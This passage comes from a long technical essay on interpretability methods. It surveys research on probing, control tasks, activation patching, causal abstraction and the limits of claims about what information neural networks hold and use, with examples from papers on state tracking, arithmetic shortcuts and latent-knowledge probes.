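|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The order at a fraction *l*/T of positions | One position longer with each layer |
| Parallel | Every order, after a fixed number of layers | The whole sequence, after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | The order at a fraction 2^*l*/T of positions | Twice as long with each layer |
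| Parity-associative | Every parity after a fixed number of layers, and the order at a fraction 2^*l*/T of positions | As in the parallel algorithm for parity, and as in the associative algorithm for the rest |

The trained networks fell into two groups, one matching the associative pattern and the other the parity-associative pattern. Probing and patching always gave the same classification for a given network. Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential or the parallel algorithm. A 12-layer model could not have used the sequential algorithm for all 100 moves, though it could have used it for the first dozen. The parallel algorithm was possible for three objects, but training did not produce it.

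Other evidence supports the division. In the parity-associative networks, some early-layer attention heads attended mainly to odd-parity moves, as a network that counts those moves would need to. The clearest of these heads did so at 80 to 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative networks did so at more than about 6%. In the parity-associative networks trained on three objects, a probe at around the second layer gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as we would expect if the activations carried only the parity of the order.

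Both kinds of network learned the task, and sometimes they differed only in the sequence of their training examples, but they hold different information. A simple probe can read the parity of the current order from the early layers of a parity-associative network. In some associative networks, such a probe can't read the parity from any layer, even though the network gets the order right and the order determines the parity. Someone reasoning from the task alone would have concluded that both kinds hold the same information.

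The difference also affects how the networks fail. Both kinds are almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then deteriorate sharply, but the associative networks generally stay accurate on longer sequences. As sequences get longer, a parity-associative network starts getting orders wrong before it starts getting their parity wrong.

Li and colleagues could influence which algorithm a network learned by changing what they trained it on first. Starting with parity led to the parity-associative algorithm, while starting with artificial documents with loose topics led to the associative one. Without this earlier training, GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. An analyst therefore can't assume that a result for one network holds for another with the same design.

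They also warn that the patterns in the table are necessary but not sufficient, so a network that shows the associative pattern may be doing something more complicated than the associative algorithm. The attention patterns in the associative networks, for example, form the expected tree, but with redundant and crossing branches. The algorithm may also vary with the length of the input. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers trained to give only the final result of a series of rearrangements seem to learn largely separate solutions for each length.

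### Sums that skip their intermediate values

The same problem arises in arithmetic. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), Lin, Xie and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 22. A typical problem is "a=1+2, b=3−a, c=b+5", and the network has to give c without first writing down a or b. Training problems had one to five steps. To stop the network from recalling stored results, they removed test problems that shared their opening calculations with training problems.

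When the steps always came in the order of calculation, the network solved every test problem of up to five steps. It solved 99% of problems with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven, although its training included none that long.

To find out whether the network worked step by step or gathered all the numbers before computing, Lin and colleagues varied problems such as "a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d", in which d is 15. Changing the first two steps to "a=4+1, d=a+10" leaves d at 15, while "a=4+1, d=a+4" makes it 9. Patching in activations from the first variation had little effect once the second step was over, while activations from the second variation had a large effect, as expected if the network computes d and passes on only that value.

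They also restricted how far back the network's attention could reach. The network failed completely when each token could attend only to the six most recent tokens, which is the length of one step. Its accuracy recovered quickly once attention could reach the result of the previous step.

Lin and colleagues then trained a network on problems whose steps came in varying orders, and it solved only about 40% of five-step problems. Accuracy fell as more steps subtracted a variable. The network solved at least 90% of five-step problems with no such step, between 9 and 20% of those with one, depending on the order of the steps, and at most 5% of those with two or more.

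In the problem "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", the network can find c by working through the steps, which gives a=8, b=5 and c=9. Or it can ignore the variables and add the numbers with their signs, 6+2−3+4, which also gives 9. The order of the terms doesn't change this total, so the shortcut works even when the steps are shuffled.

If the middle step is changed to "b=3−a", working through the steps gives a=8 and b=−5, which is 18 modulo 23, so c is 22. Chaining the numbers as before still gives 9, and treating them all as positive gives 15. A correct chain would be 4+3−6−2, in which the 6 and the 2 have changed sign because a later step subtracts the variable that contains them. Chaining is no longer simple here, because the network would have to account for how many subtractions lie between each number and the answer.

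The correct answer to the first sum is therefore no evidence that the network computed a=8 or b=5, and the failures on sums of the second kind are evidence that it didn't. A network that had computed a=8 should be about as accurate on 3−a as on a−3, and the network trained on ordered steps did handle both. If Lin and colleagues had tested only problems without subtracted variables, they would have seen accuracy of 90% or more and might have concluded that the network computed four intermediate values per five-step problem, which it probably never did.

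Accuracy alone can't rule out that the network computes a every time but has trouble retrieving it when it has to subtract it. Patching is evidence against this. Lin and colleagues changed the first number in a problem and looked for the positions that passed on the effect. Only the positions of the numbers and the output mattered for "a+3", "3+a" and "a−3", but the position of the variable also mattered for "3−a".

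However, this experiment used a larger GPT-2 pretrained on text, because the original network was too inaccurate to analyse. The larger network did not always chain numbers. With the steps in order, it solved 97% of five-step problems that subtracted three variables, but only 5% of those that subtracted four. There is good evidence that the network skips intermediate values where chaining works, but it is less clear what it does elsewhere.

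Large language models of the time showed a similar weakness. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had to answer three-step problems without writing out its working, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. This is consistent with chaining, but Lin and colleagues could not examine GPT-4o's internal computation to check.

### Letters that never become a word

A language model can write a word without first assembling it internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a case where Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku formed a word from the initials of other words. Separate features each promoted one letter, and the letters combined only in the output probabilities. If that is right, nothing in the model could respond to the word's meaning until the model had written the word and read it back as input.

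Language models don't always form acronyms this way. Anthropic's companion paper on the method, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes a smaller 18-layer model that completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". This model also has features for single letters in particular places, but they feed into a feature for words beginning with "DA" and another for "DAG". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "Digital" or "Analytics", the "DA" feature weakened, as expected if the model joins the letters before it writes them.

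The two findings are not equally secure. Both come from a replacement model, a second network that imitates the original's MLPs using more interpretable features. The imitation is imperfect, and the method does not explain why attention moves information between positions. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can test a feature that appears in the replacement model by suppressing it in the original, as Ameisen and colleagues did. If no feature for the whole word appears, the original model may not have joined the letters, or the replacement model may have failed to reproduce that step.

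Language models also seem to store the facts about a described scene without combining them. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave models descriptions of boxes and their contents. In one example, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy, and then someone swaps the contents of R and S. When asked what Box R contains, the models correctly answer "sock". They might have updated the contents of every box when they read about the swap, or they might have kept the original description and applied the swap only when a question required it.

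If the model had updated everything, the word "sock" should have reached the answer through a revised representation of Box R. Oh and Demberg patched activations in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and found that information about the sock instead came directly from the sentence that first mentioned it, while information about the boxes came through the sentence about the swap. They then identified a group of attention heads that control which part of the text the model draws on. When they gave these heads the attention pattern from a prompt whose answer was in a different position, the model's output shifted towards "rabbit", the object in that position in the original text.

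The model therefore seems to redirect the question about R to the place where S was described. When asked about R, it apparently never infers that S now contains the rabbit, although anyone who understood the story would say that this follows.

### Making the candidates compete

All these experiments compare at least two ways of doing the task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes such work as top-down, because it starts with a list of algorithms that the network could be running. The alternative is to first find the parts of the network responsible for a behaviour and then work out what they do.

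An investigator following the top-down approach begins by listing candidates, which include the method given in the task's definition, any faster methods known from theory, cruder rules that would give the right answer on most of the training data, and memorisation. The investigator can find more by examining the network's mistakes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that there is no systematic way to make this list complete. An investigator may therefore confirm the best candidate on the list while the network runs an algorithm that nobody thought of.

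For each candidate computation, the investigator then lists the intermediate quantities it computes, the positions and layers where it computes them, and the changes to the input or activations that should alter the answer. The most useful tests use inputs on which the candidates' predictions differ.

Sometimes the candidate computations reach the same answer through different steps. *Inside the Loop* (2026) describes a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly and learns to follow links around a ring of 16 nodes. Thirteen steps forward lead to the same node as three steps back. The forward route passes through twelve intermediate nodes, and the backward route through two different ones. The network went forward even when the backward route was shorter, so someone who assumed otherwise would have looked for the wrong intermediate nodes.

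In other cases the candidate computations give different answers, but only on inputs that the standard test leaves out. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied language models that read about objects being put into boxes, moved between them and removed. Their main model was CodeLlama-13B, an older open model trained largely on code.

They first asked whether the model keeps track of every box as it reads or gathers the relevant facts only when it reaches the question. A probe on the last token should recover every object's location if the model tracks every box, but only the contents of the box being asked about if it gathers facts at the end. For objects mentioned in the text, probes for every object's location stayed below 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%), while probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about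 reached nearly 90% (chance is 50%).

Tang and colleagues then examined how the model handles removal. It might cancel the link between the object and its box, or it might mark the object as gone altogether. In the standard test, no two boxes contain the same kind of object, so both methods always give the right answer. Tang and colleagues then erased the removal signal from the activations. The object returned to the answer when they erased the signal at the object's name, but not when they erased it at the box's name. This suggested that the model marks the object as gone regardless of which box it was in.

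This hypothesis predicted errors that nobody had tested for. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3, but a model that marks the hat as gone will omit it from Box 3's contents. CodeLlama-13B made this error in 84% of such cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When two boxes each contained a pill and the text removed one of them, CodeLlama-13B also omitted the other pill in 56% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. Erasing the mark restored the missing object in most of these failures.

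A third prediction was less successful. If a peach is removed from one box and then put in another, a model that ignores the order of events should leave the peach out. CodeLlama-13B did so in 62% of cases, but Llama-3.1-70B did so in only 1%, so the larger model must have some way of letting a later event override the mark. The hypothesis describes the smaller model well but the larger one only in part, and the standard test could not have shown this for either model.

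These results also show that a computation found in one setting may not occur in another. Li and colleagues found that their networks combine moves layer by layer. Tang and colleagues looked for earlier states of the box in earlier layers and did not find them. They suspect the reason is that their texts name each object when it moves, which lets the model collect the relevant sentences at the end.

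### When the candidates predict the same results

Some pairs of candidate computations pass every available test. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively to compute functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These two methods produce different intermediate values, so it matters which one the network uses.

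Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms against a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for groups of neurons that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate values, and required that changing those neurons always change the output as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed, and they found more than one way to locate each in the network. So even the strictest form of this test did not determine which algorithm the network runs.

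A different kind of intervention can sometimes show which computation the network runs. Suppose a network has two parallel pathways, each sufficient to produce the answer. An explanation that mentions only one pathway will reproduce the network's behaviour, whichever pathway it mentions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that adding interventions on single components can resolve this ambiguity. More generally, an investigator left with two explanations should look for an intervention for which they predict different results before collecting more of the evidence that both predict.

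Intervening on a network may not change its output in a way that shows which computation it runs. Suppose someone suspects that the odd-and-even network performs long division by two. Dividing 34 this way leaves a remainder of 1 from the 3, which turns the 4 into 14. The remainder from the tens always adds 0 or 10 to the last digit, and both are even, so it never affects whether the final remainder is 0 or 1. A network that did the long division correctly would therefore give the same answers as one that read only the last digit, and changing the remainder from the tens would not change either network's answers.

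In such a case the investigator can still report what the remaining candidates have in common. Both of these methods depend on the last digit, so the investigator can claim that the network uses that digit without choosing between them. A claim that it uses the remainder from the tens would be false under both methods, because the answer does not depend on that remainder. For the XOR network, one candidate algorithm first works out whether both inputs are true, and the other does not. Until a test distinguishes the two algorithms, the evidence does not support a claim that the network takes this step.

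## Showing that the information is present and used

Suppose an investigator has concluded that the odd-and-even network probably depends on the last digit. A probe trained on the activations of one layer then correctly identifies the last digit of new numbers 99% of the time. This shows that the activations for numbers ending in 4 differ from those for numbers ending in 7, and that a probe of this kind can learn to tell them apart. But a probe could also learn to do this from the input alone, so the network's computation may have contributed nothing to the result. The result also doesn't show whether anything in the network responds to the difference.

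### Information for a particular reader

Claude Shannon's standard measure of information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, for an observer who can carry out any calculation. By this measure, no layer of a network can hold more information about the answer than the input does. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with this measure using intercepted coded messages, which contain a great deal of Shannon information about the enemy's plans even if no efficient method could extract it.

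Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited observer with a chosen family of readers, such as all linear probes. A reader gives a probability to each possible value of the quantity in question, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. Usable information is the drop in the best achievable average loss when the readers see the activations:

*I*(X → Y) = *H*(Y) − *H*(Y | X)

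Here *H*(Y) is the lowest average loss any reader in the family can achieve without the activations X, and *H*(Y | X) is the lowest with them. If the family contains every possible reader, the result equals Shannon's measure.

The choice of family can greatly affect how much information is measured. For example, suppose the activations are two independent random bits, x1 and x2, and the quantity to predict is y = x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when the bits differ. Without the activations, a reader can do no better than give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, so its loss is 1 bit. An unrestricted reader that sees both bits can always compute y, so its loss is 0 and the Shannon information is 1 bit.

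A linear reader computes a score, w1x1 + w2x2 + b, and turns it into a probability that y is 1. To predict y correctly, it must give high scores to (0,1) and (1,0) and low scores to (0,0) and (1,1). But the two pairs always have the same total score, w1 + w2 + 2b, so raising one total raises the other. The loss is lowest when w1, w2 and b are all zero and the predicted probability is always one half. That loss is 1 bit, the same as without the activations, so the usable information is 0.

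A reader with a hidden layer can use one unit to compute the sum of the bits and another to detect whether both are 1. The sum minus twice the second unit's value equals y. Scaling this up can bring the reader's loss arbitrarily close to 0, so the usable information for this family is 1 bit.

The choice of score also matters. A linear rule that answers 1 unless both bits are 0 gets three of the four cases right. A paper could therefore report 75% accuracy for a linear reader that has no usable information by this definition.

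If a later layer of the network computes the XOR and writes it along a separate direction, a linear reader of that layer can recover the full bit. The Shannon information has not increased, but the usable information has. Xu and colleagues think this is a good description of what a network's layers do. So "y is present in the activations" is neither true nor false until we specify the reader. One example is the networks that tracked shuffled objects even though a linear probe could not read the parity of the order from their activations.

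Researchers often choose linear readers because the next component of a network usually begins by taking weighted sums of its input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call linear readability a decent heuristic for what later parts of a system can easily pick up. They also describe an exception in which some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use a pattern's direction to store a symbol's identity and the pattern's size to store the symbol's place in the sequence. A linear probe is poorly suited to reading this code. Even information in a convenient format goes unused if nothing receives it. *Use and usability*, a 2026 review of how several sciences think about representation, argues that information plays no role in behaviour if one brain area holds it in a decodable form but does not pass it on.

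A probe's score on the activations should also exceed the score the same probe could get on the input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only the information that the activations add to another variable. If that variable is the input tokens, the measure for the odd-and-even network excludes a last digit that the probe could have read from the final token.

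### What the probe may have learned by itself

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task from its own training labels, using the activations only to identify the input. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and trained the same kind of probe to predict these random labels. English grammar couldn't help predict them, so the probe had to memorise them word by word.

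A linear probe got 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

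The control could also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher because a probe can more easily identify each word from it, and a word's identity is often enough to predict its part of speech.

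Random labels are an imperfect control because a high score on them can reflect the network as well as the probe. Activations that identify a word clearly make it easier to look up any label attached to that word, including a random one, although control tasks assume that activations cannot help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through prompts, and it scored 74% on randomly tagged words. Selectivity would have ranked this method as the worst of the probes compared, while another of the paper's tests ranked it as the best.

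More recent work also uses controls, but designs them around the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gave all activations at the same position a single random label, which a probe could learn only from position. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, so they must have picked up something beyond position. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

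In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still recommend control tasks and take high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property. That is a fair claim about presence if it specifies which probe was used, but high selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

### A probe for truth that found an opinion

Controls of this kind assume that the researcher has correct labels. For eliciting latent knowledge, the hard cases are those where nobody does. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed to find a model's knowledge without labels, by a method called contrast-consistent search. The method gives the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe turns the two sets of activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that the respective answers are true. Training minimises

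(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second is small if at least one of them is near zero, which stops the probe from assigning a probability of one half to everything. The hope was that few things in a language model other than knowledge would behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve a loss of zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, it can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question with an odd number of letters, and do the reverse for all others.

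The proof doesn't establish which property a probe will find in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding properties to the prompts. Working mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. The probes were meant to detect whether the review was positive, but their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them identified the added word perfectly.

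In another experiment, the model had to pick the topic of a text after a prompt in which a character called Alice answered some examples. Alice was right except when the text was about a company, where she always gave the wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the probes predicted Alice's answer instead of the correct one. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. They did fairly well on all other topics, so a researcher who tested one only on those would have mistaken it for a detector of truth.

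Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the correct answers were also readable. Nothing in the unsupervised method favored them over another prominent property. It is also a guess that the unsupervised probes found "Alice's opinion". Farquhar and colleagues point out that in a version where the prompt states her opinion outright, the probe might only detect whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice or each appears once. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to a preparatory step of the original method. This step removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" prompts but leaves the next most prominent, which may not be knowledge either.

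The experiments are equally relevant to probes trained with labels. The property a researcher says a probe detects may have been correlated with another property in the training data. Researchers can build inputs in which the two properties don't occur together, as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice, and test which one the probe detects.

### Replacing the information

Information that a probe can read from a network's activations may have no effect on the output. Erasure is one way to test whether it does. The experimenter finds the directions along which a linear probe reads the last digit, sets the activations to a constant along those directions, and checks that a newly trained probe now fails. The experimenter then runs the rest of the network to see whether the output changes.

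If the answers stay the same after erasure, the network did not need the information the probe could detect. It may still have used the digit in a form that a linear probe misses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions earlier evidence that normally inactive components can take over when an experimenter disables the usual one. In that case, erasure has no effect even though the network normally uses the information.

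If erasing the last digit lowers the odd-and-even network's accuracy to 50%, the network may have used that digit, or the erasure may have damaged something else it needed. The test should therefore substitute a different value and check for the specific output that value predicts. Replacing the signal for 4 with the signal for 7 should change the answer from "even" to "odd", while replacing it with the signal for 8 should leave the answer unchanged. An experiment with only the first kind of replacement can't distinguish a network that has received a new digit from one whose computation has been disrupted.

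Tasks with more than two possible outputs make better tests, because with only two, an arbitrary answer will match the prediction half the time. Suppose a network adds 5 to a number and gives the last digit of the result. For a number ending in 4, it should answer 9. If the experimenter replaces the signal for 4 with the signal for 7, it should answer 2, which a network that was merely damaged would rarely do.

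Patching whole activations replaces everything they contain, so experimenters often patch along a single direction. If **v** is a direction of length one, and **a** and **b** are the activations on two inputs, the patched activation is

**b** + (**v**·**a** − **v**·**b**)**v**

The term in brackets is the difference between how far the two activations extend along **v**. The patch moves **b** by that amount along **v** and leaves it unchanged in every direction at right angles to **v**.

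### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this test to a whole algorithm. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a task in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two results.

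To test whether a network runs this algorithm, the experimenter looks for a part of its activations that could hold the result for the left pair. Suppose the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is "no". The experimenter replaces that part of the activations with its value from another input, whose left pair does not match. With neither pair now counted as matching, the algorithm outputs "yes", and the network should too if it runs the algorithm and stores the left-pair result there. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

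In the trained network that Geiger and colleagues discuss, no set of individual neurons passed this test. The match appeared only after a rotation of the activation space, which turns mixtures of neurons into new axes. Distributed alignment search finds this rotation by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. It adjusts the rotation in small steps to bring the effects of the swaps closer to those the algorithm predicts. The search can therefore find information spread over many neurons, but it optimizes for the same result that is supposed to serve as evidence. Both of the best-known failures of causal tests stem from this.

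### A path the network does not normally use

Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can produce exactly the predicted output through a route the network does not normally use. Their simplest example has three hidden units and copies a number from input to output. Units 1 and 3 both hold the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, and unit 1 is not connected to the output.

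On the input 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. If the experimenter patches unit 3 with its value for the input 5, the units become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as it should be. The experimenter could also patch along the direction that points equally towards units 1 and 2. The units then become (3, 2, 1), and the output, which is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, is again 5. This second patch changes the output by using the variation in unit 1, which has no effect on the output, to change unit 2, which affects the output but is the same for every input.

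Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. When a sentence about Mary and John going to a store breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model favors "Mary" as the next word. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to predict a name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but had seemed to contribute almost nothing.

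Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look in that MLP for a direction carrying the position of the names. Patching along this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the whole MLP increased the preference by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside the MLP have no effect on its output. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the patch cut the preference by only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching along it cut the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and by 127.5% after the removal.

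The finding may also explain why editing a stored fact seems to work almost anywhere in a network. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the weights, so a weight edit can also succeed by activating a dormant path in a layer that does not store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* by applying the removal check to unit 3 of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the genuine carrier. Some of unit 3's direction also lies in the dimensions that cannot affect the output, because an increase in unit 3 can cancel a decrease in unit 2. With that part removed, a patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject unit 3. They also noted that patching along the MLP direction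 changed GPT-2's actual choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. They routinely saw much higher success rates in their own work, such as around 85% in a 2023 study of the language model Alpaca.

The objection to the check is sound, and a large drop after the removal can't prove on its own that a path is dormant. But the toy network is a poor guide to GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the toy network's labels are partly arbitrary, since rotating its three units swaps the misleading direction and the genuine one. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also defended their measure by arguing that several components usually share such a signal, so one can matter without changing the final choice. The dispute is partly about the word "illusion", since neither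 side treats the MLP direction as good evidence that the model normally gets the names' positions from this MLP.

Comparing a patch along a learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place avoids some of these difficulties. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses this comparison and reports that in GPT-2's MLP, the learned direction had a large effect and the whole state did not. A larger effect from the direction is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because the genuine direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). According to the same paper, checking for abnormally large activations will not catch the problem, because a patch along one direction can activate a dormant path even though it never moves an activation further than the natural difference between the two inputs.

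### Any algorithm, any network

Rotations are a restricted kind of map from activations to the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without this restriction, some map matches any network perfectly to any algorithm for the task if five assumptions hold. The assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, no layer loses information about the input, every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, the network is large enough to fit the algorithm, and the network solves the task.

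Roughly, if a layer's activations still identify the input, a complicated enough map can look up what the algorithm would compute for that input. If each output also has some activation that produces it, the map can make every swap produce the output the algorithm requires. The map is then computing the algorithm, while the network only records the input and turns activations into outputs.

The experiments dropped the theorem's assumption that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues took an algorithm that first works out the order of the names in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and tried to match it to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With flexible non-linear maps, the match was perfect for models of every size when their weights were still random. For the 410-million-parameter model, one such map gave near-perfect results throughout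 training, although the model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A high interchange intervention accuracy therefore need not mean that the network can do the task, let alone that it uses this algorithm.

Linear maps gave more sensible results, with their success rising during training along with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues therefore lean towards linear maps, but admit that they cannot justify the preference formally. A linear map also sometimes did better than the model itself, which suggests that it too had learned some of the task. They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. An analyst who allows only linear maps may miss information stored in another form, but one who allows any map will find whatever algorithm they look for, and there is no principled way to choose a limit in between.

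Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and grant that a network implements every algorithm that some map matches to it, but they draw the milder conclusion that not every such match is explanatory. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what a network will do on inputs we have not tried. A child who solves the matching task with shapes and faces by the natural algorithm should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. We could not predict this from a map that amounts to a lookup table.

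This reply has some experimental support. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the match broke down. Geiger and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Tests of a map must use inputs that differ from the training inputs in a way that would affect a lookup table but not the algorithm, because the non-linear maps passed tests on new inputs of the same kind.

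Using only linear maps does not remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the intended variable. In one of its experiments, the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk was greater with maps more flexible than a rotation. Finding such a parasitic link does not show that the real variable is missing, since the network may represent it in a form the map cannot express. An analyst can test for parasites by varying gender and number separately, much as the experiments with Alice separated her opinion from the truth.

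### Whether the information can be wrong

Papers often make the stronger claim that a network *represents* something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets three conditions for this: an internal state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The first two conditions correspond closely to "present" and "used". The third adds a standard of correctness. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire, but it does not misrepresent anything when there is no fire.

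The experiments by Tang and colleagues on objects in boxes test these conditions well. CodeLlama-13B seems to mark removed objects, and the mark carries information because it occurs with statements about removal. The model also uses the mark. Erasing it made the model treat that particular object as present again, which is better evidence of use than a general increase in errors would be.

The model omits the hat from Box 3 after an instruction to remove it from Box 0, which suggests misrepresentation. If the mark means "this object is no longer in its box", it is wrong here, and that error explains the model's wrong answer. The mark therefore seems to meet all three of Harding's conditions.

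But the mark might instead mean "the text mentions removing an object of this kind". In that case it is correct about the hat, and the mistake lies in how the rest of the model uses it. Geiger and colleagues describe the same difficulty in general. If a network departs from a simple algorithm on some inputs, there is always a more complicated algorithm that fits its behaviour perfectly and under which no internal state is ever wrong. We can speak of misrepresentation only if we prefer the simpler description, even though it fits less well. They suggest we might prefer it because it predicts more, or because a larger system treats the departures as errors and corrects them.

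How we should read the mark depends on what we count as the model's task. If the task is to report the contents of the boxes, "no longer in its box" is the useful reading, and the mark is sometimes wrong. But training rewarded the model for predicting the next token. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an undated forum post, argues that a language model that predicts tokens well is not misrepresenting anything "by its own lights", and that measures of shared information cannot provide a standard for what counts as misrepresentation.

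Some philosophers would drop the condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like Harding's on information and use, but objects to tying representation to a particular task. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but the paper argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. That seems right about the mark, which explains the missing hat only together with the way the model uses it. The first two conditions are enough for judging access, and an investigator can establish both without deciding whether the mark was mistaken or the model misused it.

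### What a paper must state

A paper claiming that a network contains some information must name the method used to read it out, such as a linear probe of layer 6 at the final token. It must report the method's score on inputs not used to train it, along with its scores when given only the network's input and on a control matched to the most likely shortcut. It should also state which rival properties the test inputs separated from the claimed one. If the method fails, the paper can conclude only that this method could not recover the information.

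A paper that claims the information is used must report the value the experimenters put in, the output they predicted, and how often the network gave exactly that output, compared with chance. The experimenters must also include some replacements that should leave the output unchanged. If they searched for the direction or map, the paper must also report what kinds of map they allowed, whether the result held on kinds of input not used in the search, the result of the same search in a network with random weights, and what happened when they patched the whole state at the same place.

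With only the probe result for the odd-and-even network, an investigator can report that a linear probe recovers the last digit from layer 6. To claim that the network uses the last digit, the investigator must also show that replacing a 4 with a 7 changes the answer to "odd" and that replacing it with an 8 leaves the answer "even".

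## Testing whether other computations can use the information

Even if the odd-and-even network contains the last digit and uses it to sort numbers into odd and even, it might not be able to use the digit for anything else. The knee-jerk reflex works this way. A tap below the kneecap stretches a muscle, and a signal runs to the spinal cord and straight back, which makes the leg kick. The signal carries information about the tap, but this loop uses it only to produce the kick.

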